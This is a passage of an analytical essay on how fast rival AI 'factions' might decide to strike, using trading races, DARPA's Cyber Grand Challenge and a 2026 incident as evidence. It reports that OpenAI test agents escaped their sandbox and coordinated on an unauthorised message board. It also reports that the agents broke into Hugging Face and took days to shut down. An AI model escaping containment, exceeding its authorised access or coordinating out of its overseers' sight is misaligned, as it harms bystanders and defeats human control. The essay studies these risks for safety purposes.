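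The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the median lead was 46 microseconds. Light travels about 9 kilometres through glass fibre in 46 microseconds, which helps explain why firms pay to put their computers next to the exchange's. The races were so close that in about 4% of them the winning message reached the exchange after the losing one and overtook it inside the exchange's systems.

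These results give reason to doubt that fast reasoners will use their speed to check their decisions. A firm that spent an extra 46 microseconds checking each signal would lose about half of the races it now wins. Competition pushes firms to use any gain in speed to act earlier, and some have moved their trading rules from software into hardware to save time.

However, firms have little reason to check before acting in these races because mistakes lose little money. The average race was worth about £2, and about 20% of races had lost money one second later. A mistaken trade costs about as much as a missed one, so the action threshold is low enough for a firm to act on fairly weak evidence. A faction that expected a mistaken strike to start a ruinous war would have a much stronger reason to check first.

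Firms also did badly at protecting their own offers. In about 90% of races, a rival took the old offer before its owner could withdraw it. One reason is that the owner often has several rivals. If it races three firms as fast as itself, it wins only a quarter of the time. Similarly, a faction as fast as each of its rivals could still lose most races to protect something that several of them want.

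### How batch auctions remove the race

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Cramton, Budish and Shim, attributes these races to the design of exchanges. Exchanges usually process orders one at a time, in the sequence they arrive. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and owns the same equipment, one order is first and takes the whole profit. Budish (2016) notes that this happens even when the lead is a billionth of a second. Firms therefore have a reason to buy more speed however fast they already are.

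Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. A firm with the median lead of 46 microseconds would get its order into an earlier auction than its rival's only if an interval ended between the two orders. If the news comes at a random moment, that would happen in about one in 2,200 races.

The rest of the time, both orders enter the same auction, and the firms have to compete on price. In the £100 share example, rival buyers would bid the price up towards £101, and the seller would usually have time to withdraw the offer. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut investors' cost of trading by about 17%, mainly because firms that offer to trade would no longer need to charge for the risk of losing a race. They reached that figure by applying a model to their data,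 not by observing an exchange that made the change.

Batching helped in the repeated games because it gave players time to gather noisy evidence. In trading, it would help even if everyone saw the news perfectly, because it removes the reward for being slightly faster. Two factions that both noticed an unclaimed data centre could also use batched bids to settle who gets it, provided that both respected the result.

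A first strike is harder to batch. If both factions attack within the same interval, both attacks do damage, and if only one attacks, it gains because the other held back. Batching could therefore remove the advantage of firing a millisecond before a rival that is also about to fire, but not the advantage of surprising a rival that was not about to attack.

### Testing the "flash war" analogy

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law uses the 2010 crash to argue that military AI needs circuit breakers like the automatic pauses on exchanges. It overstates the speed of the crash by describing a fall of over 9% in five minutes, although much of that fall had happened earlier in the day. It also calls fast traders the "primary drivers" of the crash, which goes further than the findings of Kirilenko and colleagues.

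The seller's program reacted to volume that other programs had helped to create. Similar feedback can arise in a conflict when each side treats the other's raised alert level as a reason to raise its own. A false report can also start a market fall. INSEAD Knowledge mentions a flash crash in 2013 that followed a hacked news agency's false alert about explosions at the White House.

The circuit breaker that stopped the fall would be much harder to reproduce in a conflict between AI factions. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges that a circuit breaker depends on central control, because the exchange triggers it and traders can't refuse. Exchanges also cancelled many of the worst trades of 2010 afterwards, but nobody can undo an attack that has destroyed a data centre. The traders risked only money, and most could trade again the next day.

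Markets also have a stabilising force that wars usually lack. When a sound company's shares fall by 60%, anyone with cash can profit by buying them, and their buying pushes the price back up. Outsiders rarely profit so directly from calming a war, and some may gain from prolonging it. The quick recovery in 2010 is therefore weak evidence that a conflict between factions would settle down after a pause.

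The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty that would build circuit breakers into all military AI systems. An "escalation metric" would combine factors such as the number of combatants, the number of fronts and the variety of weapons. If the metric rose too quickly, every side's systems would pause or scale back their attacks while reconnaissance continued.

The centre itself raises the objection that an aggressor could reach its goals without triggering the pause. It answers that the metric could cover subtler aggression and that defenders could be allowed to respond in proportion. That might work for a border clash that grows over several minutes, but a one-second strike on a single data centre might add no new fronts or weapons and would be over before the metric changed. A losing faction could also trigger the pause deliberately to gain time.

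### Who could enforce a delay

AI factions with no common authority would need something else to do the exchange's job. The operator of the network between them could hold every message for one second, much like the "speed bumps" that some stock exchanges have proposed to slow the fastest traders. Both factions would have to trust the operator, and the operator would have to survive any attack on it. The delay would also work only if neither faction had another route to the other, or attack code already hidden in the other's computers.

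Another option is to build the delay into the short, inspectable program that controls each faction's weapons. This needs no referee, but it doesn't cover weapons that a faction has kept secret.

Distance could also enforce a delay. Suppose an attack required two halves of a digital key, stored on opposite sides of the Earth. Requesting and receiving the second half would take about 0.2 seconds through glass fibre and at least 0.13 seconds by radio, no matter how fast the faction could think. But a faction can copy a key as easily as any other file, so its rival would need proof that both halves weren't already in the same place.

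These arrangements work only if they bind both sides. An exchange's pause stops every trade, including those driving the price down, but a faction that pauses on its own stops only itself. In the earlier example of a one-second strike, a faction that responds after 0.2 seconds keeps 80% of its forces. If it adds a half-second pause for reflection, it keeps only 30%, and its rival has more to gain from attacking.

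Slow trading firms survive in markets even though they lose every race to withdraw an outdated offer. Aquilina and colleagues explain that a slow firm can break even with the same gap between buying and selling prices as fast firms, because its earnings from ordinary customers cover its losses. A faction has no customer income to offset a lost war, so it could survive being slow only if it had working backups.

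A faction can safely slow some of its actions without an agreement, because it can delay its own first moves and still defend itself quickly. Waddell & Reed was not racing a rival when it sold its contracts, and a program that slowed down as the price fell would probably have sold them for more. A faction could likewise move its forces or buy computing power gradually, which would give its rival fewer sudden changes to interpret.

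## Autonomous agents attacking and defending computer networks

An attack on a computer network can disable the machines that an AI system runs on. Once an attacker has access to a rival's computers, its commands take about a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth, so the decision window depends almost entirely on how long the attack takes to do its damage. Because software can run both the attack and the defence, networks are the most likely place for decision windows of a second or less.

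*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS report, warns that future AI systems could carry out entire cyberattacks at machine speed without human involvement, making it harder for people to de-escalate. It also warns that defenders may become unable to afford the best protection for all their systems, while attackers can still afford to concentrate on a few. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* takes a less certain view of which side will benefit more. It suggests that attackers could look for new flaws during an operation instead of months beforehand, leaving defenders less time to find and repair them first.

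### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a contest in Las Vegas between seven automatic systems. Each system ran its own copies of the same programs and had to find flaws in them, repair its own copies and attack its rivals', with no human help once play began. The contest lasted nearly a hundred rounds of a few minutes each.

A system's score for each program in each round was 100 points multiplied by three factors:

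- Availability ran from 0 to 1, depending on whether the program still worked and how fast it ran.
- Security was 2 if no rival had broken into the program that round, and 1 if one had.
- Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, depending on how many rivals the system had successfully attacked.

Installing a repair took the program offline for one round, which reduced that round's score to zero. A repair could also slow the program down afterwards. Rivals could inspect the repaired version, so an early repair might show them a flaw they had missed.

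Suppose a repair makes a program completely safe but 10% slower. Leaving aside the points for attacking, an unrepaired program earns 200 points in a round without a break-in and 100 in a round with one, while a repaired program earns 180. With ten rounds left, repairing earns 1,620 points, because the program earns nothing in the first round. Leaving it unrepaired earns 2,000 points minus 1,000 times the chance of a break-in per round, so repairing is better only if that chance is above 38%. The threshold falls to about 24% with 50 rounds left and rises to 80% with three left. With two rounds left, repairing is never worthwhile.

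The winner was Mayhem, built by a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. It won even though it stopped working properly partway through, partly because it had an early lead and partly because the scoring penalised inactivity fairly lightly. A system that did nothing kept its programs online, and a break-in halved its score for one round without destroying anything. An AI faction that could lose its only data centre would have much more reason to act early.

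### From break-in to containment

In July 2026, AI agents carried out an attack without rules or scoring rounds on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. According to its technical report, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Without being told to, agents running on the two models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

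Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three researchers work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

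The reports give enough times to reconstruct the main delays (all times are UTC):

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First leak of server data to first confirmed command on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, 16:07 | 11.5 hours |
| First leak to the agents' last recorded action | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, 14:14 | 58 hours |
| Hugging Face's public disclosure to OpenAI's discovery of the link | 16 July | 20 July | 4 days |
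| First leak to OpenAI's discovery of the link | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's alert to the first steps to stop its test runs | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5.6 hours |

The attack was much slower than the one-second strikes that theorists worry about. The first command came after 11.5 hours, about 23 times the flight time of an intercontinental missile. The agents then took almost 13 more hours to gain administrator access across several groups of servers. A human team that had noticed the first leak would have had most of a day to respond.

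In July, the agents spent most of their days of preparation finding a way in, and they weren't trying to destroy anything. An attacker that already had access could delete files or shut down servers far faster, so those days are a poor guide to how long a deliberate strike would take once it was ready. A defender that missed the preparation could start deciding how to respond only once the damage had begun.

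### What the automated defenders did

The break-in began on Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published the following Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July. Hugging Face credits the detection to an AI system that sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them.

That system seems to have raised alarms before anyone responded. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody combined them at the time. Gadi Evron, who hosted a briefing by Hugging Face's security team, noted that alerts had fired at the wrong level of importance (Evron, *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*). Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on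 any day of the week.

The automated defenders helped with detection and, later, with analysis, while the security team cut off the agents' network access. In effect, Hugging Face's defence went through human approval, unlike the attack. Letting software cut the connection automatically might have saved up to two days, but a false alarm could then have taken the company offline. The systems in DARPA's contest faced the same trade-off with every repair.

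Hugging Face's response was only one reason the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had reached the end of their runs by the morning of 12 July, including every central coordinator they identified. The number of actions that Hugging Face later recovered fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July, before the security team intervened. An AI faction at war would have no reason to let its agents stop on schedule, so the 58 hours may make the defence look more effective than it was.

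AI agents did speed up Hugging Face's analysis afterwards, processing more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the days the company says it would usually take. The safeguards on commercial AI models had blocked this work because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker preparing one. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run. A faction running its own models wouldn't depend on an outside supplier in this way.

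### Warnings that OpenAI missed

In the nuclear false alarms, people rightly doubted a warning, but OpenAI's staff discounted one that was real. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

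The mistake is understandable, because a test of hacking ability produces activity that looks like hacking. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, relaying a Reuters investigation, adds that OpenAI often runs many tests at once and that staff sometimes struggle to monitor the results.

Stopping a test does little harm compared with letting a real escape continue, so even a fairly confident belief that the activity was harmless wouldn't have justified continuing the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several missed warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

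OpenAI did act on a second alert, on 5 July, after agents overloaded one of its internal services. It took the service offline that day and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents had reached the public internet again by another route.

The third alert came on 19 July and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems. Agents took full control of one of the underlying machines in the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs. An agent completed its assigned test task at 17:34, three minutes before the responders stepped in.

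Stopping the models took longer still. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, but it later found another saved version in light use and shut that down on 29 July. Although OpenAI owned these models and wanted to stop them all, it took ten days after the alert to find the last one. This case suggests that even an honest AI faction could give its rival an incomplete list of its own copies. Proposals for factions to inspect each other's copies depend on each faction knowing where all of its own are.

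Almost all of these times come from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how OpenAI detected or investigated the attack, so they can't confirm that part of the account.

### Finding out who was responsible

Even a faction that retaliates only after actual damage has to know who caused it. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried it out but not which model was involved or who was running it.

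OpenAI didn't know either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts this contact on 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face to cancel these login details and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

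The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which carried the Reuters investigation, reported that the FBI knew about the attack before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't identify them.

The two companies settled the attribution within a day of comparing their evidence. Two AI factions could compare theirs in seconds if each knew whom to ask and was willing to share. A faction that had attacked on purpose would have no reason to cooperate, and OpenAI's openness probably made the attribution faster than it would be between enemies.

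Some activity took far longer to trace. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed its servers as early as 13 May, almost four months before. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed part of this activity in August, and that researchers found no evidence of a breach in May. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them publicly.

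A quick counterattack in July would probably have hit the wrong target. According to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the agents ran the whole campaign from a compromised system on a third company's infrastructure. An AI faction that struck back at the apparent source would have damaged a bystander, which might have treated the strike as an attack on itself.

The agents' purpose was just as easy to misread. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the attack, writes for SANS, a security training organisation, that responders couldn't distinguish scattered pieces of test code from real malicious software. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. A faction that retaliated on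 the same mistaken suspicion, instead of rebuilding, could start a war.

### Speed and numbers

The attack, which both companies describe as fast, got its speed mostly from the number of agents. The 7,677 actions recovered from 11 July average about one every 11 seconds across the whole group. A few dozen people working in shifts could type commands at that rate. The true rate was probably higher, because Hugging Face could recover only some of the records.

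The agents benefited from trying many actions because a failed action did not end the attack. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and found that most achieved nothing. When the defences blocked one route, the agents tried another and later returned to earlier leads. The few successful actions were hard to spot among thousands of failures. Evron reports an estimate that the attack cost about $100,000, so a faction could afford many such attempts.

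A defender can also run many copies of a model at once. If an attack produces 10,000 alerts an hour and a language model needs ten seconds to assess each one, about 28 copies could keep up. Each alert would still take ten seconds, so extra copies would not help against an attack that finished in one second. Security chiefs at Evron's briefing were also concerned about how slowly language models respond, and suggested using simpler programs to sort the alerts first. Those programs would be faster but worse at judging what a rival intended, so a faction that relied on them would lose much of the benefit of careful reasoning.

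The attack also spread quickly among the agents. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but more than 50 joined the message board within a few hours of the first message. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon took part in it. They acted together without human approval, as an AI faction would, but their only goal was to pass a test, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

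This pattern of joining complicates the models of crisis stability, which treat each side as a single decision-maker with one action threshold. A faction made up of many agents might start a war because one of them attacked and the rest followed. If each of 700 agents has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly starting an attack during a crisis, the chance that at least one does so is about 7%. A faction could reduce this risk by requiring a central check before any agent attacked, but the check would use up part of its decision window.

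### Accidental intrusions in a crisis between rivals

The attack on Hugging Face wasn't the only one of its kind. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed within about a month that their agents had broken into real organisations during tests, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks*. In July the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first completely autonomous ransomware attack. That conflicts with the post-mortem Lee co-wrote, which calls the attack on Hugging Face the first fully autonomous attack.

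Fortune reported that a later version of Sysdig's ransomware targeted trained AI models, which are expensive to replace and may have no backup copies. Used against an AI faction, such ransomware would target the models that make up the faction.

All these attacks were one-sided. Hugging Face wasn't preparing to attack OpenAI's agents, and the agents had no reason to fear that it would, so neither side had to decide whether to strike first. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how quickly agents attack and how slowly people identify them, but they provide no direct evidence of how two AI factions would behave in a crisis.

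Runaway tests affect how a faction should interpret an intrusion. If they caused nine intrusions for every deliberate attack, and the two looked alike, an intrusion would have a 10% chance of being deliberate. A faction that acts only when it is at least 60% sure an intrusion is deliberate should then wait. However, a hostile rival that knew this could disguise a real attack as a runaway test.

A faction could check whether its rival was peaceful by telling it about the intrusion and seeing whether the intrusion stopped. OpenAI took more than five hours after the alert on 19 July to begin stopping its agents, so a peaceful rival could easily fail this check if it had only seconds to respond. A rival run entirely by AI might react much faster, but it would first have to recognise that the agents were its own.
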